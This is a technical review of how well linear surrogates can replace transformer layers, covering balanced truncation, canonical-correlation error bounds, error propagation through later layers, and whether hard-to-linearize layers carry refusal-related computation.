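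A one-state system shows how close the bound can be to the true worst case. Let h(k+1) = 0.5 h(k) + x(k), with the state itself as the output. Then P and Q are both 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, which sums to 4/3, so the Hankel singular value is 4/3 and the bound for deleting the state is 2.67. The worst input is a long constant signal, which drives the state to twice the input, so the true worst case is 2. If the state decays more slowly, with 0.9 in place of 0.5, the bound is 10.5 and the true worst case is 10.

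The theorem has three main conditions:

- The system must be linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output.
- It must be stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1. Otherwise the effect of an input never dies away, and the infinite sums generally have no finite value.
- It must be time-invariant, with the same A, B, C and D at every step.

### State-space layers meet the conditions

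Some sequence models contain components of this kind. *State-space models* replace attention with a running state that each new token updates, so they don't have to store every earlier token. In the simplest versions, the matrices are fixed after training and the update is linear.

Chahine and colleagues shrink these models during training. At intervals, their method computes each layer's Hankel singular values and finds the smallest number of states that account for a chosen share of the values' total. If that number is small enough to justify the reduction, the method deletes the other states and training continues. Models that start large and shrink this way perform better than models trained at the small size from the start.

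The bound applies only at the moment a state is deleted, and a state that matters little early in training could become important later. Chahine and colleagues can limit how far each Hankel singular value moves in one training step, using a classical result on the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. They can't prove that unimportant states stay unimportant, so they rely on experiments to show it. In a more cautious variant, they remove about 10% of the states at a time, train briefly, and restore the saved model if the validation score gets worse.

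Other researchers have given up the worst-case guarantee to get a better ranking. Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, point out that worst-case measures emphasize a peak amplification that real tasks may rarely trigger. Balanced truncation also mixes the states together, which destroys the diagonal form of A that makes many modern state-space layers fast. Padhy and colleagues keep the diagonal form and score each state by the total output energy that a single brief input would produce through it:

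E_i = ‖C_i‖² ‖B_i‖² / (1 − |λ_i|²)

C_i and B_i are the state's output and input weights, and λ_i is its decay factor. The corresponding worst-case score has (1 − |λ_i|)² in the denominator, so it gives much more weight to slowly decaying states.

The two scores can rank states differently. Suppose a slow state has a decay factor of 0.9 and a numerator of 1, and a fast one has a decay factor of 0.5 and a numerator of 10. The slow state has the higher worst-case score (100 versus 40), but the fast state has the higher energy (13.3 versus 5.3), so the choice of score determines which one to delete. Padhy and colleagues used the energy score to remove an average of 60.8% of the states on a set of long-sequence tests, without retraining, with an average accuracy loss of 0.29%. The energies of the states only approximately add up to the energy of the layer, so the method provides a good ranking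 but not a bound.

*Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied the same theory to a different architecture, models that use long convolutions. In a long convolution, each output is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, and the weights depend only on how far back each input is. The paper used the Hankel spectrum of each convolution to decide how many states a replacement would need, then fitted a small state-space system to that convolution. A converted model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text ten times as fast as a comparable transformer, and the conversion did not reduce its quality.

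In all these cases, the guarantee applies to a linear system inside a layer. The layer also contains nonlinear operations, such as activation functions or the multiplications that surround each convolution in Massaroli and colleagues' models. So even in a state-space model, the sum of the discarded values does not bound the error in the final prediction.

### Why attention and MLPs fall outside them

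Softmax attention fails the first condition, even in a one-dimensional head that uses each token's number directly for its comparisons and its output. If the tokens are 0 and 1, the second token's weight on itself is e/(1 + e), or 0.73, so its output is also 0.73. Changing the tokens to 0 and 2 would double a linear system's output to 1.46, but this head's weight on the second token rises to 0.98 and its output to 1.96.

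Attention also fails the third condition, because its weights change at each position. Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment freezes these weights, which makes the head linear but not time-invariant, and the frozen version is valid for only one prompt. Selective state-space models have a milder form of this problem, because their matrices depend on the input. Chahine and colleagues treat these models as time-varying systems and discuss an extension.

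The difficulty is different for an MLP, which has no memory between tokens and so no running state to truncate. Its Hankel singular values therefore reduce to ordinary singular values, as in Moon's version. This is the Eckart–Young case again, which doesn't apply because the MLP has an activation function between its two matrices.

One could also treat depth as time, as Nettasinghe and Joseph do. Near a single prompt this gives a linear system, but every block has its own matrix. The residual connection carries the stream forward at full strength, so some directions probably won't decay. A transformer has finitely many blocks, so the sums stay finite, and versions of the theory exist for time-varying linear systems. But a bound from those versions would compare a small linear model with a larger one and omit the gap between the larger one and the transformer.

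### The exact error of a linear surrogate

Neural Block Linearization (Erdogan et al., NeurIPS 2025) avoids these conditions by measuring how linear each attention sublayer is on real text. It calculates the canonical correlations between the sublayer's recorded inputs and outputs and uses them to derive an upper bound on each surrogate's error. It then replaces the m sublayers with the lowest bounds.

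To calculate the canonical correlations, rescale the inputs and outputs so that all directions have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The cross-covariance of the rescaled vectors is

M = C_YY^(−½) C_YX C_XX^(−½)

and its singular values are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on. The first is the highest correlation between any direction in the input and any direction in the output. The second is the highest among directions uncorrelated with the first pair.

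The surrogate's exact error follows in a few lines. The covariance of what the least-squares surrogate leaves unexplained is

C_YY − C_YX C_XX⁻¹ C_XY = C_YY^½ (I − M Mᵀ) C_YY^½

The total squared error is the sum of this matrix's diagonal entries. Let u_i be the output-side singular vectors of M. Dividing by the total output variance gives the normalized error:

1 − R² = Σ w_i (1 − ρ_i²)

w_i = u_iᵀ C_YY u_i / Tr(C_YY)

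The factor 1 − ρ_i² is the share of variance along the i-th canonical direction that no linear map can predict, and w_i is the weight of that direction in the total output variance. When the output is no wider than the input, as in attention sublayers, the weights add up to 1, so the error is a weighted average of the unpredictable shares and cannot exceed 1.

The proof in Erdogan and colleagues reaches an exact expression of this kind and then drops the weights. Since no weight can be larger than 1, the result is a valid upper bound:

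1 − R² ≤ Σ (1 − ρ_i²)

### What the bound loses

Dropping the weights removes the information about which directions carry the variance. Suppose a sublayer has two outputs with variances of 99 and 1, and its canonical directions lie along them. The weights are then 0.99 and 0.01. The table compares a sublayer whose large output is almost linear with one whose small output is almost linear.

| ρ² of the large output | ρ² of the small output | True normalized error | Bound |
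|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The bound is the same for both surrogates, even though the first has an excellent R² and the second a very poor one. It happens to be tight for the second but is 45 times the true error for the first.

The same information matters when choosing a surrogate's order. In the second case, an order-1 surrogate that kept the direction with the highest canonical correlation would reproduce the small output and have an R² of about 0.01. One that kept the large output would have an R² of about 0.20, even though that output's correlation is much weaker.

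The gap between the bound and the true error grows with the number of dimensions. In a sublayer with h outputs, the weights average 1/h, and the bound replaces each weight with 1. Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions. If every canonical correlation in one of its sublayers were 0.999, the true error would be 0.002 and the bound would be 8.2. The true error never exceeds 1, so a bound that large is useless as a guarantee.

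The bound is informative at this width only if 1 − ρ² averages less than 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, which corresponds to a typical canonical correlation above 0.9998. A single output direction that no linear map can predict at all raises the bound to 1, even if that direction has almost no variance.

Whipp's measurements suggest how demanding this is, although they concern MLPs. In block 2 of GPT-2, the surrogate has a normalized error of only 0.004, but the median R² of its 768 output dimensions is 0.16. The unexplained share of any output dimension is a weighted average of the 1 − ρ² values, so at least one of them must be 0.84 or higher. The bound must then also be at least 0.84, which is more than 200 times the true error. If the output dimensions were uncorrelated, the bound would exceed 300. They are probably correlated, so the bound could be well below 300, but it would have to be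 extremely low to give a useful guarantee.

### Including the residual does not rescue it

In practice, Erdogan and colleagues compute the bound after adding the sublayer's input to its output, which makes the bound lower.

How much the bound falls when the input is included depends on how much the sublayer adds. Suppose the sublayer's output F is uncorrelated with its input X, so that a linear map can't predict any of it, and is t times as large as X in every direction. Including the input then lowers each 1 − ρ² from 1 to t²/(1 + t²). In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the bound drops below 1 only if t is less than about 1/64. One could probably delete a sublayer that adds so little.

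A more typical late sublayer adds more than that. If the stream consists of 30 earlier contributions of equal length and the next sublayer adds one more, F has 1/31 of the variance of the sum. The bound is then below 1 only if a linear map explains more than 99.2% of F in a typical direction. A linear map is very unlikely to explain that much of an attention sublayer, because it receives only the token's own vector, while F also depends on other tokens. The bound therefore almost certainly fails as a guarantee for models of this size.

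Neural Block Linearization's bound requires the covariance matrices C_XX, C_YX and C_YY, which also give the exact error on the calibration data, so there is no computational reason to use an upper bound 4,096 times too large. For new text of the same kind, a researcher can measure the surrogate's error directly on held-out passages. With 256 independent passages, the standard error of the average is one-sixteenth of the standard deviation between passages. This is a statistical estimate for one kind of text, and Neural Block Linearization's bound is also limited to the text used to compute its covariances. Balanced truncation's bound covers every possible input.

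### How well the ranking works

A bound that is too large everywhere can still put layers in the right order. There is even a case for leaving out the weights. The exact error gives the most weight to high-variance directions, which are often not the ones a model relies on. The unweighted sum treats all directions as equally important. That is also wrong, but it is not obviously worse, and the way to settle it would be to rank layers by both measures and compare the pruned models. (Neither measure takes account of how later layers respond to the error.)

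The results for Mistral-7B are good up to a point. The table gives its average score on eight benchmarks, and the intact model averages 70.2. The deletion method is again DROP.

| Attention sublayers removed (of 32) | Replaced with surrogates | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 |

The first eight replacements together cause a loss of 0.2 points, the next four 1.7, and the last four 9.5. A good ranking would produce this pattern, but a poor one might too, because several replacements together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Replacing sublayers in random order, or starting from the highest bound, would show how much of the result comes from the ranking.

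The advantage over deletion also varies by benchmark. With 16 sublayers removed, the surrogates raise the average score by 5.9 points, but more than half of that gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the model scores 76.7 with surrogates and 49.8 with deletion. On MMLU, both versions score far below the intact model's 65.3. The version with surrogates scores 33.0 and the version with deletions scores 24.9, about the level of guessing on questions with four possible answers. On the other six benchmarks, the surrogates add between 0.8 and 4.6 points.

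Whether a layer looks replaceable also depends on the benchmark. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced 12 whole blocks of Mistral-7B, MMLU fell only from 65.3 to 55.9, but HellaSwag fell from 81.1 to 43.7. A single score for each layer can't predict both outcomes.

The ranking is at least quick to compute. Calibration takes about 26 seconds per layer for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, or roughly a quarter of an hour for all 32 layers. For the 405-billion-parameter version, with 126 layers, it takes about 13 hours. But an auditor still has to fit the surrogates, because the bound and the surrogate come from the same recorded activations. The ranking only lets the auditor skip inserting each surrogate and running the model. That test is practical when layers are replaced one at a time, and it measures behavioral fidelity directly.

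### The bound against cosine distance

Erdogan and colleagues also claim that choosing layers by their bound works better than choosing them by cosine distance, the measure that ShortGPT and ReplaceMe use. Cosine distance is simpler because it requires no covariance matrices or theory of linear prediction.

On Mistral-7B, with web text as the calibration data, the two criteria select the same sublayers for the best 4, 8, 12 and 16. Yet the comparison lists different benchmark scores for the two criteria. Replacing the same sublayers with the same surrogates should give the same scores, so something else must have varied between the runs or in the reporting.

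The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is no stronger. The two selections differ by only one sublayer at both 12 and 16 replacements. The Llama rows of the comparison repeat scores from the paper's main results, so they are not a separate test. In one row, the printed average is 58.0 but the benchmark scores average 62.5, an error that matters because the two selections are nearly identical.

It is not surprising that the bound and cosine distance agree, because Erdogan and colleagues compute the bound on the sublayer's output with its input added. Both measures are therefore low for any sublayer that adds little to the stream. The bound could still identify a sublayer that adds a lot but does so linearly, which cosine distance would miss, but this almost never changed the selection on these two models. Computing the bound on the sublayer's output alone would better test whether canonical correlations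 contain useful extra information.

The results support linear replacement more strongly than they support the bound. The overlap makes the comparison with DROP, the deletion method in the table, more convincing. DROP also ranks sublayers by the similarity of their inputs and outputs, so on Mistral-7B it probably deleted the same sublayers that Erdogan and colleagues replaced. If so, the difference between 58.8 and 52.9 comes from the surrogates.

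### Why the ranking prefers late layers

Neural Block Linearization mostly selects attention sublayers from the later part of the model. This matches the deletion experiments, but it does not show that late attention is more linear, because the residual stream also grows with depth. If one sublayer comes after 5 earlier contributions of equal length and an equally nonlinear one comes after 30, their unpredictable shares with the residual included are 1/6 and 1/31 in each direction. The later sublayer's bound is about five times lower, even though the two are equally hard to approximate.

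A low bound can mean that a sublayer's output is close to linear in its input, or only that the output is small compared with the residual stream. An auditor should therefore not use the ranking to locate nonlinear computation.

The preference for late layers also depends on what replaces them. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) tests a different replacement in a 12-layer model, switching the first k layers from softmax attention to *linear attention*. Linear attention is called linear because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. It is not a linear map, because it still moves information between tokens with weights that depend on those tokens.

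In that test, the early layers could be converted with the least loss. Their attention had a measured rank of only 2 or 3, so a few dimensions could describe how it routed information. Converting later layers with higher ranks as well raised perplexity steadily, by 7.0% for the first seven layers and 11.8% for the first ten. The measured rank predicted that increase well, which suggests that a simple statistic can be useful when it fits the type of replacement. However, the sweep always began with the first layer, so it did not test the late layers alone.

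The two results are compatible. An early attention sublayer may move information between tokens in a simple way that linear attention can imitate with a few dimensions but a surrogate fitted token by token can't.

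## Does a small error in one layer stay small in the model's output?

A surrogate's error passes through every later block before it reaches the model's predictions, and those blocks can shrink or magnify it. An error of the same size can therefore be harmless at one layer and ruinous at another. Weighting the error by how strongly later layers respond to it is better justified than using R², but the evidence that the weighted error predicts perplexity is mixed. Bounds that hold for every possible input are far too loose to use.

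### How an error travels

Suppose a surrogate in block k leaves an error δ in the residual stream. Each later block j adds some vector F_j(h) to the stream h, so its Jacobian is

J_j = I + ∂F_j/∂h

The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, and the other term is the block's reaction to the error. If the error is small, the final vector is off by about

Δ ≈ J_L ⋯ J_{k+2} J_{k+1} δ = M_k δ

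where L is the number of blocks and M_k is the product of all the later Jacobians. This is the same chain rule that Nettasinghe and Joseph used to predict the effect of deliberate pushes. The squared output error is

‖Δ‖² ≈ δᵀ M_kᵀ M_k δ

R² depends only on the average of ‖δ‖². Suppose the surrogates for two layers each leave a squared error of 0.05, and later layers multiply the first error by 0.2 and the second by 3. The squared output errors are then 0.2² × 0.05 = 0.002 and 3² × 0.05 = 0.45. The second is 225 times the first, although the two surrogates look equally faithful. Errors within a single layer can also differ this way, because M_k stretches some directions and shrinks others. This could be one reason why replacing llama-160m's first MLP degrades the model so much despite the high R².

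### Weighting the error by its effect

To score a whole surrogate, average over the calibration data. Let Σ = E[δδᵀ] be the covariance of the error, and let S = E[M_kᵀM_k] be the average sensitivity of the output. If the error at a token is unrelated to the model's sensitivity there, then

E‖Δ‖² ≈ Tr(S Σ)

Ordinary squared error is Tr(Σ), which treats S as the identity. To measure the change in the predictions, we can instead set S = M_kᵀFM_k, where F is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution. Half of Tr(SΣ) then approximates the average KL divergence. This S is the matrix G in Su and colleagues' formula.

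Keung, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization*, derive the same kind of score for quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. They multiply each token's error by that token's own Jacobian before averaging, so they don't need to assume that the errors and Jacobians are unrelated.

The weighting changes less about the surrogate itself than one might expect. Setting the derivative of the weighted error with respect to W to zero gives

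S (C_YX − W C_XX) = 0

and if S is invertible, the solution is the ordinary least-squares matrix. A full-rank surrogate therefore stays the same, and the weighting only changes how it scores against surrogates for other layers. (With a separate weight for each token, the best matrix would change too.)

For a low-order surrogate, the weighting also determines which directions to keep. A theorem in *Mind the Approximation* (2026), a study of compressing vision models, implies that the best rank-k surrogate comes from truncating the singular value decomposition of

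S^½ W C_XX^½

This assumes the sensitivity separates into an input part and an output part. C_XX measures how strongly the text excites each input direction, and S measures how strongly each output direction affects the predictions. They play the same roles as P and Q, respectively, in balanced truncation.

Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, make the connection exact. They shrink nonlinear simulations, including one of a fluid jet with about 100,000 variables, by putting the covariance of the states in place of P and the covariance of the output's gradients in place of Q. If σ_i² are the eigenvalues of the product of these two matrices and the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, the mean squared output error from keeping r coordinates is at most

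σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_n

Unlike the classical bound, this one covers nonlinear functions. But it bounds the error of the best possible function of the kept coordinates, and that function may also be nonlinear. A small bound would therefore show that few dimensions matter, but not that a linear map can replace the layer. Transformer activations also have massive outliers, which make them far from Gaussian.

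Few studies have tested this approach on neural networks. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) used it to cut a classifier of handwritten digits from 1,024 hidden dimensions to 277, and accuracy fell from 96.60% to 95.45%. Hamadouche and Hussain trained a new network with the smaller widths, though, so the result is better evidence for how many dimensions to keep than for which directions to keep. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) tested balanced truncation on groups of GPT-2 Small's weights. Under aggressive compression, perplexity stayed below 30 for seven groups, compared with three under ordinary truncation.

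### What the estimate costs

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, M_k has about 17 million entries for each token, and computing it exactly takes 4,096 backward passes. Otto and colleagues use sampling instead. They draw a random vector ξ with uncorrelated entries of variance 1, and one backward pass gives g = M_kᵀξ. The average of ggᵀ over many draws is S.

For a language model's predictions, the equivalent is to draw the next token from the model's own distribution and take the gradient g of its log-probability with respect to the layer's output. A surrogate's score is then the average of ½(gᵀδ)², where δ is the surrogate's error in that output. Summing gᵀδ over all the tokens in a passage before squaring also captures errors that reach later tokens through attention. One backward pass gives g at every layer, so an auditor could score surrogates for all the layers from the same passes instead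 of inserting them one by one.

Methods that choose individual weights need far more sensitivity information. The full sensitivity matrix for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 280 trillion entries, so *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) uses compressed approximations of it. The method rounds weights to minimize the whole model's KL divergence.

### Where the first-order account breaks down

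The derivation assumes the error is small enough for the Jacobians to stay fixed. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu et al., 2026) tested this by adding random noise at one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and tracking its size relative to the residual stream. Noise with 0.01% of the stream's length grew steadily with depth, wherever it was added. Noise with 1% of the stream's length also grew when added early, but in the middle and later layers it shrank, and the stream turned back toward its original direction.

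A fixed product of Jacobians scales all errors in the same direction by the same factor, so it cannot shrink a large error and magnify a small one. Jing and colleagues suggest that larger errors engage the nonlinear parts of the network, such as normalization and softmax, which push the residual stream back toward its usual states.

Surrogate errors are usually of the larger kind. If a sublayer adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream and a surrogate explains 80% of its variance, the error is √0.2 × 0.1, or about 4.5% of the stream's length. A first-order score could therefore exaggerate the damage from replacing middle and late layers. Where the change begins is hard to say because Jing and colleagues scaled the noise to the length of all the tokens' vectors together. A few massive activations could dominate that length, making the noise on an ordinary token much larger than 1%.

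Relative errors can also shrink because the stream grows. Basu and colleagues measured ρ, the squared relative error after a layer divided by the squared relative error before it. In GPT-2 Small, ρ was below 1 at all 11 transitions between layers, mainly because the stream grew faster than the error. In Mistral-7B, it was below 1 at only 17 of 31 transitions.

An error near the end of the model has few layers left to absorb it. When *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected bit errors into three models, accuracy held up if the errors were in the early or middle blocks but fell if they were in the last three or four. For Microsoft's Phi model, the drop on a science exam was only one or two percentage points.

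### How well sensitivity predicts perplexity

The clearest success comes from quantization. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that for small errors

perplexity increase ≈ Σ α_l t_l²

where t_l is the relative error in layer l's weights and α_l is a constant for that layer. The errors enter squared because training leaves the model near a minimum of its loss, where the first-order effect vanishes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicted perplexity well from 8 bits per weight down to about 3.

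An auditor can't apply this formula to linear surrogates because it concerns errors in the weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that weight errors match a layer's output error only if the inputs vary equally in all directions. A surrogate for an MLP also has no original matrix to compare with.

The evidence that sensitivity helps reduce output error is stronger for choosing what to keep within a layer than for ranking layers. In *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025), low-rank compression weighted by the loss's sensitivity consistently beat methods that used only the activations or a cruder measure of sensitivity. In *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026), weighting tokens by their gradients cut excess loss by a factor of about three, but only in numerical simulations.

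Keung and colleagues' results are weaker than they look. On 100 small synthetic networks, adding the Jacobian term with one fixed strength reduced the average output error by at most about 4%. Using calibration data to choose the best of nine strengths for each network reduced it by 14–18%. But picking the best of nine slightly different quantized networks would probably reduce the error even if the Jacobian term carried no information.

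For ranking layers, Basu and colleagues use an error budget, defined as one divided by the product of the later layers' ρ values. In GPT-2 Small, they report a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's budget and the damage from compressing it, whereas the theory predicts a negative correlation. A large budget means that later layers shrink the error a lot, so compressing that layer should do less damage. But the early layers have both the largest budgets and the worst damage, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that these layers confound the result.

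They had modest success with a different score, the distance of a layer's ρ from 1. This score correlated at 0.46 with the perplexity increase from removing single layers of LLaMA-2-7B, but at only 0.12 in Mistral-7B, where the correlation was not statistically significant. Jing and colleagues used a similar measure, the growth of injected noise between a layer and the end of the model, to adjust how many weights they removed from each layer. With 70% of the weights removed, this adjustment lowered perplexity by 7.13%.

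Per-layer error alone is sometimes enough to predict how much the model's output will suffer. In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026), the rank correlation between per-layer activation error and perplexity was 0.97 across nine compression settings. Those settings all compress the model throughout, so differences in sensitivity between layers may largely cancel out. Per-layer error can be misleading when comparing texts. In *KVSculpt* (2026), which compresses the stored information about earlier tokens, one text had 2.4 times the per-layer error of a second text, but the second had 14 times the KL divergence of the first.

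No published study seems to have ranked linear surrogates by Tr(SΣ) and compared the ranking with measured perplexity. The closest work is probably Lemoi and colleagues' adjusted Block Influence, which ranks blocks for deletion.

### Replacing several layers

When several surrogates are in place, each one's error travels to the end, and the errors add up:

Δ ≈ Σ M_k δ_k

The squared length of this sum includes a cross term for every pair of errors. If twelve errors have the same size at the output and are unrelated, the squared length is 12 times that of a single error. If they all point the same way, it is 144 times that of a single error. If they oppose one another, it can be close to zero. Scores for single layers contain no information about these cross terms.

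Both extremes occur in real models. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) found that summing the separate layer errors underestimates the true error, and that the gap grows as more blocks are compressed, which fits Balogh's result for twelve MLPs. But *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) found that after one set of blocks was deleted from Llama-3-8B, deleting more lowered perplexity from 188 to 24.

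Trained models partly cancel errors from earlier layers. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compared a quantized Qwen3-32B with the original, block by block. The error in what each block added tended to oppose the error already in its input. Over the first 48 of 64 blocks, this offset 50.2% of the squared error that the blocks introduced. Removing the opposing part of the error in blocks 17 to 48 made the final relative error 2.94 times as large. There was almost no cancellation with random weights, so it must come from training.

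A linear surrogate may not preserve this. Suppose earlier replacements shift a layer's input by e. The original layer would change its output by about J e, where J is its Jacobian, while the surrogate changes its output by W e. The surrogate therefore adds an extra error of

(W − J) e

on top of its ordinary one. The least-squares fit constrains W only in directions that vary in the intact model, and e may point elsewhere. If the layer's cancellation depends on its nonlinear response, the surrogate loses it.

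### Refitting in sequence

The usual remedy is to fit the surrogates in order, from the first replaced layer to the last. After inserting each surrogate, one runs the altered model, records the inputs that now reach the next layer to be replaced, and fits the next surrogate to those inputs. *QuaSAR* (2026) fits small corrections to quantized layers this way, because if they were all fitted on the original inputs, those inputs would not match the ones they receive when used together.

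QuaSAR fits each correction to what the original layer would output on the altered input. The other option is to fit it to the layer's output in the intact model, so that each replacement is also fitted to correct errors from earlier layers. Refitting to either target can't increase the squared error at that layer on the calibration data, but the model's final error can still rise.

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, studies the second target for quantization. He proves that undoing inherited errors helps on average in linear networks if the rounding errors are suitably random, and gives counterexamples with nonlinear activations. In one counterexample, the network multiplies its input by 1.4, 2 and 0.72, so an input of 1 should give 2.016. Rounding each weight separately gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, because the errors happen to nearly cancel. Compensating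 for the first weight's error raises the middle weight to 2.8, which rounds to 3, so the output becomes 3.

Partial compensation works well in practice. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B at 4 bits, Guo found that correcting at half strength lowered perplexity in all 12 combinations of model, test text and calibration sample. The gains were small. For Qwen on Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 12.64 to 12.32. Full strength can be worse than half. Guo cites results for Llama-2-7B at 3 bits in which perplexity was 10.88 without compensation, 7.90 at half strength and 8.17 at full strength.

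Corrections can also overfit. In Pythia-160M, none of the corrections increased its layer's error on the calibration text, but up to 12 of 48 increased it on new text. Choosing the corrections' strengths by the whole model's loss didn't solve the problem. On the text used to choose them, Llama-3-8B's loss per token was 0.021 lower than with strengths chosen layer by layer, but on a novel it was 0.075 higher.

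These experiments used rounded weights, which stay close to the originals. Linear surrogates change a layer much more, so refitting might help them more, but it would also have larger errors to correct. Repeating Salfati's five-block replacement with refitting would be a good test.

Refitting a surrogate to compensate for earlier errors also makes it a less accurate description of the original layer, because part of its matrix corrects other surrogates' errors. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a smaller model, but an auditor who wants to interpret the matrix is better off fitting it to the original layer's behavior, even if perplexity is higher.

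### Why guaranteed bounds grow so large

A guarantee for every input requires a number K_j for each block, its *Lipschitz constant*, which is the most the block can stretch any change in its input. The bound is then

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ · K_{k+1} ⋯ K_L

If each of 30 later blocks can at most double a change, the bound is about a billion times the original error.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, derive a worst-case bound for the rounding errors that computers make while running a transformer. For L identical blocks of width d, it grows as

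(1 + 4√d · a · c)^L

Here a measures the size of the matrices that attention uses to compare tokens, and c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of their product. Even if a and c were both 1, a model with GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 blocks would have a growth factor of about 4 × 10²⁴. This factor is too large to be informative for any realistic rounding error, and surrogate errors are much larger than rounding errors.

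Budzinskiy and colleagues also simulated 5,000 small transformers with random weights and 40 blocks. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower because a few very large errors dominated the mean. Trained models should have smaller errors, since Chen and colleagues found that the final error in a randomly initialized Qwen3-32B was 5.5 times as large as in the trained one.

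The bounds are so loose because they assume the error points in the most amplified direction at every block. Suppose a block with 4,096 dimensions stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves the others unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, but it stretches a random error by a root-mean-square factor of only about 1.9. Over ten such blocks with unrelated directions, the worst-case bound on growth is 10²⁰, while the root-mean-square growth is about 480.

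A model can be trained to have a small Lipschitz bound, but it then predicts less accurately. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter model that has a bound below 10 and predicts 21% of tokens correctly. Matching an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4% raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

Basu and colleagues replace each K_j with the measured growth of the residual stream and get much smaller products, below 530 for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But as they point out, the stream's growth doesn't limit how much an error can grow, so these products are estimates rather than guarantees.

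### Worst-case or average-case?

An average-case error estimate is usable for an auditor, but it can miss the inputs that matter most. If a hidden behavior appears only after a particular phrase, a surrogate could have a tiny average error on ordinary text and still fail completely on that phrase. A worst-case bound would cover the phrase, but a bound of 10²⁴ is too loose to distinguish a good surrogate from a bad one.

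Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many of a model's predictions change. In Chen and colleagues' quantized Qwen3-32B, average benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the most likely next token changed at 8–13% of positions.

An auditor can learn more by measuring how often the change in predictions exceeds a chosen limit. If the change stays below the limit on all of 3,000 independent test passages, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 passages of the same kind would exceed it. This bound doesn't apply to inputs that an adversary chooses. For those, the auditor can search for the prompts where replacing the original layer with the surrogate changes the predictions most. The worst case is at least as bad as the largest change found, but the search may miss worse prompts.

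## Do the layers that are hard to linearize carry the safety-relevant computation?

The evidence so far doesn't establish a link, in either direction, between how hard a layer is to linearize and whether it carries safety-relevant computation. No published study seems to have measured both on the same parts of the same model, so any answer has to combine separate results. Some of these could suggest a link. The attention sublayers that are easiest to replace come late in the model, while Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, traced the refusal of harmful requests mainly to MLPs, especially those about a third of the way through. But when Balogh replaced MLPs one at a time in other models, the easiest ones to replace were sometimes at that same depth.

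### Is refusal complicated or simple?

Safety-relevant computation may be concentrated in the layers that linear surrogates approximate poorly. This is plausible because whether a request is harmful often depends on a combination of words. A question about killing a computer process is harmless, and so is one about a person's health, but a question about killing a person may not be.

Suppose a layer receives two yes/no features, a for a violent verb and b for a human target, and outputs 1 only if both are present. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is

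−¼ + ½a + ½b

and its R² is 2/3. It gives the harmful combination a score of 0.75, and either feature alone a score of 0.25. A later layer that refuses above 0.5 would still make the right decision every time. But the gap between the harmful request and the nearest harmless ones has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, so a little noise could make the model refuse questions about computer processes. A linear surrogate could therefore miss a third of this layer's variance and still preserve most refusals.

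The rival hypothesis is that refusal is simple and nearly linear, so it could be computed in layers that are easy to linearize. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* proposes that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. This would be an implicit two-way classification, which a few components might be enough to perform.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for a simple mechanism. According to Zong and colleagues, the paper found one direction in each model's activations that strongly controls refusal, and changing the activations along it changed how often the model refused. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later argued that several such directions together form a multi-dimensional cone.

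Both accounts describe how a model represents the decision to refuse, not how it computes that decision. The layer in the example above writes its answer as a single number, so the answer lies along one direction even though the function that produces it is nonlinear. A single refusal direction is therefore compatible with both hypotheses.

### Searching for safety-critical weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that only about 3% of the model's parameters matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These weights were easier to separate from generally useful ones in the MLPs than in attention.

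Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, reached a different conclusion. They looked for neurons (whole rows or columns of a weight matrix) that were important for every harmful query in a set. The neurons they found held less than 1% of all parameters and were mostly in attention, in the first several layers.

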